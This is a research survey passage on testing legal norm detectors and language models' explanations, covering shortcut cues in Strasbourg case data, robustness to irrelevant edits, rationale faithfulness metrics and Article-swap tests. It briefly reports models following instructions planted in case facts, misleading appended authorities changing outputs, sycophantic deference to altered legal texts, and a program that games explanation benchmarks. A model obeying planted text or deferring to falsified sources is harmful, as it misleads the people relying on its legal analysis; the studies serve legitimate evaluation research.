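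The 92% overstates how well anyone could predict the label from punctuation, because the words were chosen partly for supporting the correct label and so naturally lead a model towards it. In allegation prediction, at least 99.5% of Legal-BERT's answers stayed the same when the team made one small edit, such as masking a preposition or removing a paragraph number. This doesn't show that the model used the right cues, because a model that draws on hundreds of weak cues can give the same answer after losing any one of them.

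### Language models and irrelevant details

Prompted language models are less likely to learn a dataset's layout, because nobody has trained them to match low paragraph numbers with a label. But tests from 2025 and 2026 show that irrelevant details still change their answers to legal questions. These tests are weaker evidence that such details also change which norms a model considers relevant, since most of them measured something else.

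*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) changed legally irrelevant details in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial online. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts, for which 16 models had to choose a sentence. The sentences changed often, and some details shifted them systematically in one direction. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. However, a model can slightly change a prison term, measured in months, even when it would list the same norms.

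Hu and colleagues also had to decide which details were irrelevant to which crimes. They left bribery cases out of the test on defendants' occupations because a bribe-taker's job can matter legally. A word that is a shortcut for one norm may therefore state the deciding fact for another.

If a model changes its answer after a detail is edited, that doesn't show the detail was responsible, because any edit might have had the same effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 919 medical exam questions and switched the patient's gender. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant.

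They then repeated an earlier medical study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style. With paraphrases as a control, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the control doesn't remove every bias. The medical result should reassure a reviewer only a little, because a detector that changed one answer in seven after a harmless rewording would be unreliable even if it had no bias.

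Irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) added sentences about beautiful scenery around or within 100 multiple-choice law exam questions. Accuracy generally fell for three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, and the ranking of the models changed. Typing errors had similar effects. Lou and Shin present this as a first demonstration, and 100 questions can't establish how large the effect is in stronger models.

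Models can probably ignore scenery more easily than irrelevant details related to the subject. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which tested models on general questions, irrelevant text from the same field distracted them more than text from a different one. For a model that identifies norms, a similar distraction would be a medical examination mentioned in a pension dispute. Lou and Shin also point out that legal benchmarks generally, like the Strasbourg data, use facts that experts have already tidied up.

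Chen, Cai and colleagues did ask for the applicable provisions, but they tested stability by appending invented legal authorities or demands for a particular verdict to Chinese criminal cases. Neither addition should have affected the answer. GPT-5.2 named the same set of provisions before and after in only about 6% of cases, and their larger system, LexGuard, did so in 26%. These cases typically involve four or five provisions, and a single change to the list counted as a failure. Text designed to mislead can therefore change the list, which is a different problem from sensitivity to an innocent detail.

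In Strasbourg cases, newer models seem to use other cues. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study, reports that models relied too heavily on the findings of national courts, including some that higher courts had overturned. The models also tended to predict violations and to cite too many paragraphs of the facts. In a Turkish case about printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, a model's conclusion was vague, possibly because the national courts had disagreed.

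Performance also varies with the state being sued. *HALF* (2025) ran fairness tests on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and o4-mini. The disparity in macro-F1 on Strasbourg cases was between 5.6 and 10.6 points across states but at most 2.4 across applicants' genders. The tests compared different cases rather than changing the country's name within the same case, so complaints against some states may be harder to classify.

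The evidence on rewording is mixed. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), models judged whether a legal term covered a scenario, and their answers were not robust to changes in the question. Some gave the same answer to most scenarios regardless of the facts. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), the wording of the instructions affected models' judgments about rule violations, but the judgments still followed the rule's text and purpose, so a model can apparently understand a rule and still be sensitive to how someone asks about it.

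The language of the question can also affect a model's answer. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave 11 models scenarios in eight languages, and the models accepted limits on rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. These results concern whether a model accepts a limit, and its answer could change with the language even if it named the same right each time.

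Researchers could adapt the existing designs to test directly whether a model identifies the relevant norms. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses pairs of war scenarios that differ only in the countries' names. In one pair, an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and the model rates how severe the violations of international law are. Researchers could ask the model which rules are at issue and check whether its list stays the same, as it should, whichever country dropped the bomb.

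To separate the effect of the country from the effect of any edit, each pair would need a third version that keeps the names but rewords a similar amount of text. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark on Korean court tasks, gives credit only if a model is right on both the original case and a version with a changed detail such as gender. That is a sensible standard for reliability, but a model could fail it because of the specific detail that changed or because the text was edited at all.

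Comparing the probability a detector gives to each norm is also better than comparing only the final lists because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 is a real change that doesn't alter a yes-or-no answer. To test the health cue, for example, researchers could take two copies of a property dispute and add a routine medical examination to one and a routine bank visit to the other. If the examination raises the probability of Article 3 more than the bank visit does, the detector is using a shortcut.

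## Checking the passages a model points to

A detector that names Article 3 could also highlight the passages that led it to do so, which researchers call a rationale. A reviewer would know where to start reading if it highlighted a beating at a police station, and could dismiss the Article at once if it highlighted a medical examination for a disability pension. Some methods score how much each word influenced a finished prediction, and others make the model select part of the text first and predict from that part.

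### Convincing reasons and actual reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the nicer-looking explanations. However, none of the highlights would reflect how the system reached its answers.

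An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. If a model trained on the flawed 2019 Strasbourg data highlighted the word "represented", no lawyer would accept that as a reason for its prediction, but the highlight would accurately show the shortcut the model used.

A reviewer who only wants to find the relevant part of a long transcript needs only plausible passages, since she can judge for herself whether they raise the norm. Faithfulness matters when someone has to decide whether to trust the detector on new kinds of cases. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. For instance, a judge might see a convincing reason for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the actual basis for the prediction. They also argue that people can't assess faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could would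 already understand the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by experimenting on the model.

### Deleting the passage, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, proposed two such experiments. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text without the rationale, and $p(y \mid \cdot)$ the probability that the model gives to its original prediction $y$:

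$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r)$$

A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the passage alone supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does, and high comprehensiveness, because removing the passage weakens the prediction.

Suppose a detector gives Article 3 a probability of 0.90 and highlights one paragraph about a beating. Given only that paragraph, it gives 0.85, and given only the rest of the text, it gives 0.80. Sufficiency is the first drop, 0.05, which is good, and comprehensiveness is the second, 0.10, which is poor. The paragraph is enough for the prediction but not necessary. Other paragraphs may describe more beatings, or the detector may be relying on a routine medical examination that it didn't highlight. Comprehensiveness is therefore more useful for finding shortcuts.

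The two measures can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an invented model that has four input features. With scores rescaled so that the full input has a probability of 1, one explanation has a sufficiency of 0.65 and a comprehensiveness of 0.75, while another has 0.70 and 0.95. The first is better on sufficiency, where lower scores are better, and the second is better on comprehensiveness, where higher scores are better. The researchers argue that evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

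Both measures also depend on how the model handles text with pieces missing. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this with a program that detects whether a text is whole, a rationale or a remainder. The program leaves the model's output unchanged for whole texts and, for the other two, outputs whatever probability improves the score. On film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights for whole reviews. With the program, even randomly chosen words scored better than the best method did without it.

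Few developers would cheat like this, but an ordinary model's confidence may also drop simply because a text with gaps looks unlike anything in its training data. The drop is then weak evidence that the model relied on the deleted passage.

### Selecting paragraphs before predicting

The model that Chalkidis and colleagues built in 2021 selects its rationale as part of making the prediction. It gives each paragraph of the facts a score between 0 and 1, keeps those above 0.5 and discards the rest. This is a hard mask, and the model predicts the alleged Articles from the paragraphs that remain. Nobody tells it which paragraphs are the right ones. Instead, training penalises it for keeping too many or too few:

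$$L_s = \left| T - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of paragraphs, $z_i$ is 1 if the model keeps paragraph $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the target share. Chalkidis and colleagues set $T$ to 30%, roughly the share of paragraphs the court refers to in its reasoning. Their best version also had to predict better from the paragraphs it kept than from randomly chosen ones.

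Such a rationale may not be faithful, even though the model predicts only from the paragraphs it keeps. The model mixes information across paragraphs before it discards any, so a paragraph it keeps can carry information from one it drops. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting claims of faithfulness like this one without testing them.

The deletion tests gave fairly good results, with average sufficiency of 0.04 and comprehensiveness of 0.20. Micro-F1 was 72.8 with the full facts, 70.5 with only the selected paragraphs and 55.9 with only the discarded ones. The discarded paragraphs still scored far above random guessing (30.8), which fits the finding that the topic of a Strasbourg case is visible almost everywhere in the text. However, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness figures cover only Articles that applicants had alleged, so they exclude the rationales for false alarms, which a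 reviewer would most want to recognize quickly as unfounded.

Chalkidis and colleagues then compared the selections with those of a legal expert, who had marked the paragraphs supporting the allegations in 50 test cases. They used mean R-precision, the share of the model's top-ranked paragraphs that the expert had also marked. Santosh and colleagues later used a similar measure in their tests for shortcuts. The best version scored 53.6, compared with 35.1 for random choice. The other versions scored between 48.9 and 51.9, and the best version's lead over them is within the variation between training runs.

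The expert had left nearly half of the model's top paragraphs unmarked. He also said that part of his selection could be enough to justify an allegation, so an incomplete rationale might still convince a reader. Chalkidis and colleagues did not have the resources to test this possibility.

A more practical limitation is that the model makes one selection of paragraphs for the whole case, not one for each Article. If it named both Article 3 and Article 5 for K.I., who was awaiting extradition, a reviewer could not tell which paragraphs were about ill-treatment and which were about detention. A paragraph also counts as correct if it supports any of the allegations, even one the model missed.

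### Better predictions with the same overlap

Xu and colleagues made a finer comparison in 2023, using the words their two specialists had highlighted separately for each alleged Article. They tested models that predict violations from the facts and the allegations. They identified the words behind each prediction with integrated gradients, a method that moves in steps from a blank input to the real text and adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each word at each step.

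Three of the models read only the facts and the list of alleged Articles. Three others also read the text of the Article in question.

| | Facts only | Facts and Article text |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-macro-F1 for violations | 58.0 to 58.4 | 61.2 to 61.4 |
| Kappa with first specialist | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Kappa with second specialist | 0.09 | 0.09 to 0.10 |

Giving the models the Article's text improved their predictions by about three points on this strict score and by four to nine on the ordinary F1 averages. Their overlap with the specialists rose by less than 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance, so the better F1 did not mean that the models had learned to identify the right passages.

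But these models were already given the Articles at issue, so they didn't need to find the passages that made an Article relevant. Integrated gradients also scores individual words, while lawyers highlight phrases and sentences, which lowers the overlap even where both pick out the same event. Comparing whole paragraphs, as in the 2021 study, can instead overstate the overlap, because a model gets full credit for a paragraph even if it relied on an irrelevant word in it.

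### Passages that made no sense to a lawyer

In January 2026, Namazov and colleagues had a legal expert read the extracted passages and judge whether they were useful. The model being explained was LegalBERT, a small encoder (a model that classifies text but can't write it). They trained it on a balanced set of Strasbourg cases to predict whether the court had found any violation, without having to identify the Article at issue, and it reached an F1 of 0.77.

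The study compared two main extraction methods, MaRC and ISR. MaRC gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights until the high-weight words support the prediction, the remaining words don't, and the selection is short and made of connected stretches. ISR tries seven ways of scoring words, one of them random, with several passage lengths. For each case, it keeps the passage whose removal changes the model's output most.

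Their versions of the two deletion measures compare each drop in probability with the drop caused by blanking out the whole text. If blanking everything lowers the probability by 0.4 and deleting the rationale lowers it by 0.3, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.75. Higher scores are better on both measures. They also measured LegalBERT's F1 when it predicted from the passages alone, which should be high, and from the text without them, which should be low.

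| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from passages alone | F1 without passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

LIME fits a simple model to the predictor's behaviour around one case, and attention uses the weights that the predictor itself puts on words.

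MaRC clearly has the best scores in the first two columns, but its procedure is designed to produce these two qualities. In the other columns, attention is best when LegalBERT is given only the passages, and LIME is best when it is given everything else. In a further test, Namazov and colleagues removed the same share of words for every method and retrained the classifier. Attention was best again, and ISR beat MaRC. That test controls for the length of the passages, but retraining produces a new model, which may not rely on the same words as the original.

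In the random row, removing randomly chosen words lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, almost to the level of random guessing. This is a reason for caution about all the deletion tests, because much of the drop evidently comes from damaging the text, regardless of which words are removed.

For the human test, one expert, who knew which Article the court had found violated, marked passages in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second expert then read only the passages and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one. MaRC's passages met neither criterion in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's met neither in nine. Ten cases are too few to rank the two methods, and MaRC's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The first expert's passages were sufficient far more often, although they were shorter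 in total than MaRC's.

The main complaint was that the passages were incomprehensible. Many were strings of nouns, stray dates or clauses that broke off just before the important fact. In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute about a flat in Moscow, ISR extracted 25 snippets that the second expert called random words, including "agreement . 7 . on" and "in moscow . 9 . on 10".

The passages are not entirely random, though. Fourteen of the 25 contain a paragraph number, usually with the end of one paragraph and the first words of the next. Together they include all but two of the numbers from 4 to 19. Santosh and colleagues had found that models trained on older Strasbourg data relied on paragraph numbers. Perhaps LegalBERT was again using the layout, for example as a clue to the length of the case, and ISR correctly identified the text it used. Or ISR may tend to select the joins between paragraphs,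 whatever the model used. The expert's verdict is consistent with both explanations, because useless passages can come from a bad extraction method or from an accurate one applied to a model that relies on irrelevant text.

### Using models as judges

Expert reading is expensive, so Namazov and colleagues asked three open models, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Gemma-2-27B, to make the same judgments. Llama came closest to the second expert, with a kappa of 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient and 0.29 on whether they supported a violation. Gemma agreed with the expert less often than expected by chance on both questions. Showing the models some of the expert's own judgments raised Gemma's agreement but lowered Llama's. These estimates are very uncertain because the test used only 30 sets of passages, and Llama's kappa of 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.71.

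These judges are much less capable than the models of late 2026. However, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to rate written legal analyses, and these models' ratings also agreed with each other but only weakly with those of trained law students.

### Passages that language models cite themselves

Asking a prompted model to quote its evidence avoids broken snippets. Brandl and Eberle (2024) tried this with four small open models in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. In one task, which resembles norm detection, the model decides whether a news article contains evidence of a particular indicator of forced labour, as defined by the International Labour Organization.

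The words the models picked influenced their predictions, while methods that score words from outside the model tended to select formatting and other structural elements. The models' agreement with human highlights depended heavily on the length of the text and the difficulty of the task. Agreement was mostly moderate, with kappas of 0.4 to 0.6, on English film reviews of about 18 words, but a transcript of an AI assistant's work may be thousands of words long. Brandl and Eberle also asked for highlights only when the model had classified the text correctly, so their results don't cover the reasons a model gives for a false alarm.

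In the 2026 study that used the newer judges, a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, analysed 22 Strasbourg cases on freedom of expression and cited the paragraphs of facts it relied on. Measured against the paragraphs the court cited, its citations had an F1 between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on the prompt. If the model and the court had cited the same number of paragraphs, about half would have matched. GPT-5.4 did not have to identify Article 10 as the issue, so the F1 measures how well it supported an analysis, not how well it found the norm.

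### Does expert disagreement excuse the models?

A defender of these models could reply that lawyers also disagree with each other. The mean kappa between Xu and colleagues' two specialists was 0.24, so no model could closely match both. If two good lawyers can highlight different passages for the same Article, a model that highlights a third set may be just as correct.

Low overlap between the passages a model points to and those an expert marks does not prove that the model's reasons are bad. The facts in Strasbourg cases are repetitive, and a prisoner's complaint may appear in his letter to the governor, in a doctor's report and in a court ruling. A lawyer could reasonably mark any of the three. The score of 53.6 in the 2021 study is particularly hard to interpret because only one expert marked the paragraphs, and a second expert might have scored 60 or 90 against the first.

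Human disagreement explains only part of the gap in Xu and colleagues' study, where the models agreed with either specialist at most about half as much as the specialists agreed with each other. Some of the rest may come from comparing scattered words with whole phrases.

It also has little force against the findings of Namazov and colleagues, because their second expert judged whether the extracted passages were any good and didn't compare them with her or his own selection. Lawyers seem to agree better on the quality of given passages than on which passages to select. In preparation for the study, several experts judged individual passages from five other cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance like kappa but allows more than two annotators), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. They found that only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages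 supported the outcome.

But that study tested whether the passages supported a violation, which is a much stricter standard than relevance. Two of the snippets from the dispute over the flat mention eviction. That is far from proof of a violation of Article 8, but the article protects the home, so the word "eviction" would give a lawyer a reason to check it. The failure rates of 70% and 90% would probably be lower if the same methods were used to detect relevant norms.

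A fairer test for such a detector would show experts whole paragraphs instead of fragments, without telling them which norm the detector had named, and ask which norms they would check. The test should also include paragraphs chosen by another expert and paragraphs drawn at random. If the experts named the detector's norm about as often from its paragraphs as from the other expert's, the passages would be useful to a reviewer, even if they overlapped little with anyone's highlights. The test should include false alarms, where convincing passages could do the most harm. To find out whether the detector had used the paragraphs, researchers could delete them, see whether it still named the norm, and compare the result with deleting the same number of other paragraphs from the same case.

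## Checking whether the cited norm drives the decision

Language models can also explain their answers in prose. A model asked whether a state broke the Convention will usually name the Article, describe what it requires and then give a verdict, much as a judge would. The verdict may not have followed from the Article, though readers will tend to assume it did. The model may have answered "violation" because the facts sounded bad, and mentioned the Article because legal writing usually mentions one.

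A reviewer of AI assistants has the same problem. Suppose an assistant refuses to book a trip with a customer's saved card and cites the principle on spending without permission. If the assistant would have refused without that principle, rewriting the principle won't change its behaviour, and the citation is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next time.

### Changing the Article and keeping the facts

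Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether verdicts depend on the law. They kept the facts of a case the same and changed the Article in the question. In their invented example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. They first ask the model whether the state violated Article 8, on private and family life. They then ask the same question about Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment, which the facts don't obviously raise. Both times, they tell the model to reason step by step, name the law it relies on and end with a verdict.

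A model that applies the Articles correctly should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation both times, its verdict may depend only on the facts.

The test covered seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. For each pair of Articles, it used 30 real Strasbourg cases from LexGLUE's violation data. It also included US Supreme Court cases, confidentiality agreements and a task on precedents. Across these tasks, the models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. With Articles 8 and 3, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases, depending on the model. With Articles 6 and 14, which were tested on five models, it changed in 46.4% to 65.5%.

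The high naming rates are not evidence that models can identify relevant norms, because the prompt supplied the Article and told the model to name its authority. The model that overlooked Article 5 in K.I.'s case could not have made that mistake here. The swap tests whether the verdict depends on a norm that someone else has already identified.

Some verdicts would change after any edit, so Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the question without changing its meaning. The rewording changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each of five models changed its verdict. The last column covers only cases in which the court found a violation of exactly one of the two Articles.

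| Model | Article 8 reworded | Article 8 or a placeholder | Article 8 or 3 | Article 8 or 3, true answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8 | 51.7 | 31.0 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

Swapping the Article changed the verdict 17 to 35 percentage points more often than rewording did, so these models respond to more than the phrasing. With 30 cases, though, the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for Qwen3-14B's 31.0% runs from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most differences between models could be due to chance.

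Model size and legal training made no clear difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 changed its verdict in 40.0% of the Article 8 and 3 cases, in the middle of the range for the smaller models. A model trained for legal reasoning changed its verdict in 33.3%, although Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct that model from partial files. In a separate test, the five models in the table followed an instruction planted in the case facts more often than they changed their verdicts when the Article changed.

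### When the same verdict is right

The raw percentages are easy to misread because an unchanged verdict can be correct. The court had found a violation of Article 8 in 15 of the 30 cases. If it found no violation of Article 3 in any of the 30, a model that answered every question correctly would change its verdict in 15 cases, or 50%, because "no violation" would be right under both Articles in the other 15. A range of 31.0% to 58.6% is therefore not obviously far from what perfect answers would produce.

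The last column of the table deals with this problem. When the two true answers differ, a model must change its verdict to get both right. The five models changed theirs in only 21.4% to 53.3% of these cases, while tossing a coin for each answer would produce a change in half of them. An unchanged verdict means one of the two answers is wrong, so the models made at least one mistake in 46.7% to 78.6% of these cases.

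But a mistake doesn't prove that the model didn't use the Article. It may have applied Article 3 but set the threshold for inhuman treatment too low. LexGLUE also records no violation of an Article when nobody complained of one, so a few of the answers marked wrong may concern questions the court never considered.

A changed verdict is also ambiguous, because replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changes the question as well as the authority. A model that tended to answer "no violation" whenever the question mentioned torture would change many verdicts without applying either Article to the facts.

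Sadhu and colleagues checked for this by replacing the second Article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. Both Qwen models changed their verdicts more often with the placeholder than with Article 3. This looks like instability, but some of the changes may show that the model took account of the authority, because "no violation" is a sensible answer to a question about a provision that doesn't exist. Sadhu and colleagues regard the confound as unresolved.

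The precedent task keeps the question fixed. A model reads an excerpt from a US judgment that cites an earlier case, then picks which of five statements describes what the earlier case decided. Replacing the earlier case's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice 0% to 21.7% of the time. This edit is cleaner, but it is a weaker test of whether the model relies on the cited case, because the rest of the excerpt may be enough for a model, or a lawyer, to find the answer.

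They also tried to find out when the verdict formed. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they estimated from its internal state which verdict it favoured, counting a verdict only if it scored at least 1.5 times as high as the next one. With $\ell_i$ for the estimate after sentence $i$ and $n$ for the last sentence, the model commits at

$$t^* = \min\{\, i : \ell_j = \ell_n \text{ for every } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n \,\}$$

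The point of commitment is the earliest sentence after which the estimate never changes. In the Strasbourg cases, no model committed before it had named the Article. This is weak evidence that the Article influenced the verdict, because the models usually name it in their opening sentence and the first estimate comes at the end of that sentence. For Articles 8 and 3, the models named the Article again at or after the point of commitment in 20% to 70% of cases. A model can use an Article without repeating its name, so these figures don't measure how often the models used the Article.

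### Several norms behind one decision

Removing a norm that supported a decision can also leave the decision unchanged, because another norm supports it too. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars it from admission. The model Gemma-4-12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. That reason is true, but if the family reduces its assets and applies again, owning the home will still disqualify the family.

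Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the collection of smallest sets of facts that each force the refusal, and $C$ the set of facts the explanation cites. Leaving aside facts that define what the applicant is asking for, changing the cited facts can reverse the decision exactly when

$$C \cap R \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } R \in \mathcal{R}$$

For the family, $\mathcal{R}$ contains the sets {assets} and {home}. The explanation cites only the assets, which aren't in {home}, so changing them can't reverse the refusal. A researcher who changed the assets and saw the same decision might wrongly conclude that the explanation was false.

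Arunkumar scored 141,750 explanations that 20 models wrote for decisions under seven sets of rules. When several reasons applied, the correctness of the cited reasons predicted no better than chance whether changing them could reverse the decision. Using GPT-6 Luna as a judge led to a similar problem, since it approved nearly every explanation when asked whether the reasons were correct. It did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

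Stronger models usually cited enough reasons that their explanations could reverse the decision. The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons. Reasoning models still failed fairly often when four or more independent reasons applied. The standard prompt asked for two to four sentences. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve.

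An assistant can correctly cite one norm and leave out another that also supports its decision. If it cites privacy when refusing a request that a spending rule would also have required it to refuse, a reviewer may relax the privacy rule and wonder why the assistant still refuses. To test properly whether a decision depends on the cited norm, researchers have to remove the norms that support the decision both one at a time and together.

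### Deleting the rule

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a version of this test on guardrails, which are models that check whether a conversation breaks a list of written rules. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the list. The correct verdict then changes from "unsafe" to "safe", while the conversation and the question stay the same.

Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail built to follow user-supplied rules, switched in only 36%. It had apparently learned which kinds of content are usually unsafe, and often still judged them unsafe when no rule prohibited them. The comparison somewhat overstates Qwen3-4B's advantage, because it detected few violations even with the full list (its F1 was 26.9%), and a model that tends to answer "safe" will often be right when "safe" becomes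 the correct answer. Some of the remaining rules may also have prohibited the content.

With some changes, the method could test both whether a model detects the relevant rules and whether its decision depends on them. The prompt would contain the whole rulebook but not identify the rule at issue. The model would name the relevant rules and make a decision. Researchers would then delete the rules it had named and ask it to decide again. If its decision stayed the same, and experts agreed that nothing left in the rulebook supported it, the named rules had probably not driven it.

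Even a model that passed such a test might apply rules badly. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about how EU laws amend, extend and repeal one another, along with the texts of the laws. They altered the texts to support a wrong answer, for example by changing a date of application or an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they still relied too much on the altered texts, and larger models were more prone to this.

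In a swap test, such deference would count as dependence on the law. Operators who supply the rules may want that deference, but it is a weakness in a detector that searches for rules, because the detector may retrieve an outdated version and follow it.

### Good legal reasoning and correct verdicts

A model can also go through the right legal steps and reach a verdict that doesn't depend on them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent Strasbourg cases and told it that Article 10, on freedom of expression, was at issue. The court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, and then whether the interference had a basis in law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society.

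One prompt described only the task, and another gave the four steps as written by a legal expert. For another, the model worked out the steps itself from the court's official guide to the Article. Three senior law students compared each analysis with the court's own and rated how fully it covered each step.

| Prompt | Students' rating (out of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 3.95 | 0.82 |
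| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 0.77 |
| Steps from the court's guide | 4.22 | 0.77 |
| Always answering "violation" | | 0.77 |

The expert's steps produced the best analyses but no more correct verdicts than always answering "violation". The score of 0.82 is only one case better, with 18 of 22 verdicts correct instead of 17. Across 60 rated analyses, the correlation between the rating and a correct verdict was 0.08. Analyses with correct verdicts had an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.20 for those with wrong verdicts.

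A model's verdict may not follow from its reasoning. In the Turkish case about prisoners' printouts, GPT-5.4's analysis using the expert's steps strongly suggested that the interference had been unlawful. An unlawful interference is a violation, so the analysis should have ended there. Instead, the model went on to the remaining steps and didn't find a violation on that ground.

The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Only five of the cases ended without a violation, and most ratings were near the top of the scale. The students' ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09. Ratings that noisy would hide a moderate link between good reasoning and correct verdicts.

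The same noise helps explain why ratings from the study's three model judges correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the students' average rating. Even a perfect judge would probably reach only about 0.5, according to a standard formula for measurement error. The judges also agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41), perhaps because the models share tendencies that the students lack.

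### Testing written explanations

Norm detectors have had fewer tests of this kind. Pawar and colleagues deleted the sentences that their trained model, AoS, relied on most, up to three for each norm. AoS then dropped the norm in only 12% of its Strasbourg predictions, but in 43% of its Indian ones. When given only those sentences, it named the norm again in 90% of the Strasbourg predictions and 71% of the Indian ones. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the 12% figure is low because the Strasbourg case descriptions are long and repetitive. They didn't try deleting random sentences for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much more the chosen sentences mattered than others.

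They did not run this test on the prompted models' prose explanations. Instead, at least two of the paper's own authors rated each of 300 explanations from 0 to 2. GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged between 1.85 and 1.95, and only 4 of its 150 were unacceptable. But all 300 explanations came with correct predictions, so the ratings don't show whether the explanation of a false alarm would look as convincing.

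Even some correct predictions came with false reasons. In a dispute over premium bonds, a model correctly answered that Article 6, the right to a fair trial, didn't apply, but the reason it gave was that the matter was civil, not criminal. Article 6 expressly covers civil rights. A model that actually relied on that reason would miss Article 6 in every unfair civil trial, but a score based on this case alone would show no error.

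*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tests prose explanations using a method that Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method inserts random adjectives into the input. If the prediction changes, the new explanation should mention the inserted word. For instance, if adding "elderly" before "prisoner" makes a detector name Article 3, its explanation should mention the prisoner's age. If the prediction stays the same, the test provides no information about the explanation.

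*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts an earlier method that edits the explanation instead of the facts. The model first answers with its own explanation in the prompt. It then rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and, in a new session, answers again with the rewritten version in the prompt. If its answer changes to match, the original explanation counts as faithful. This test seems too lenient, since a model that relies on whatever text it receives, like the models in the study of altered EU laws, would pass easily.

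A model can also explain a decision by proposing a change to the input that would reverse it. Researchers can test this explanation by making the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' proposals reversed their decisions more often. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that were closer to the evidence humans had marked, which made the explanations more convincing. But the explanations were also less faithful, because these edits reversed the decision less often.

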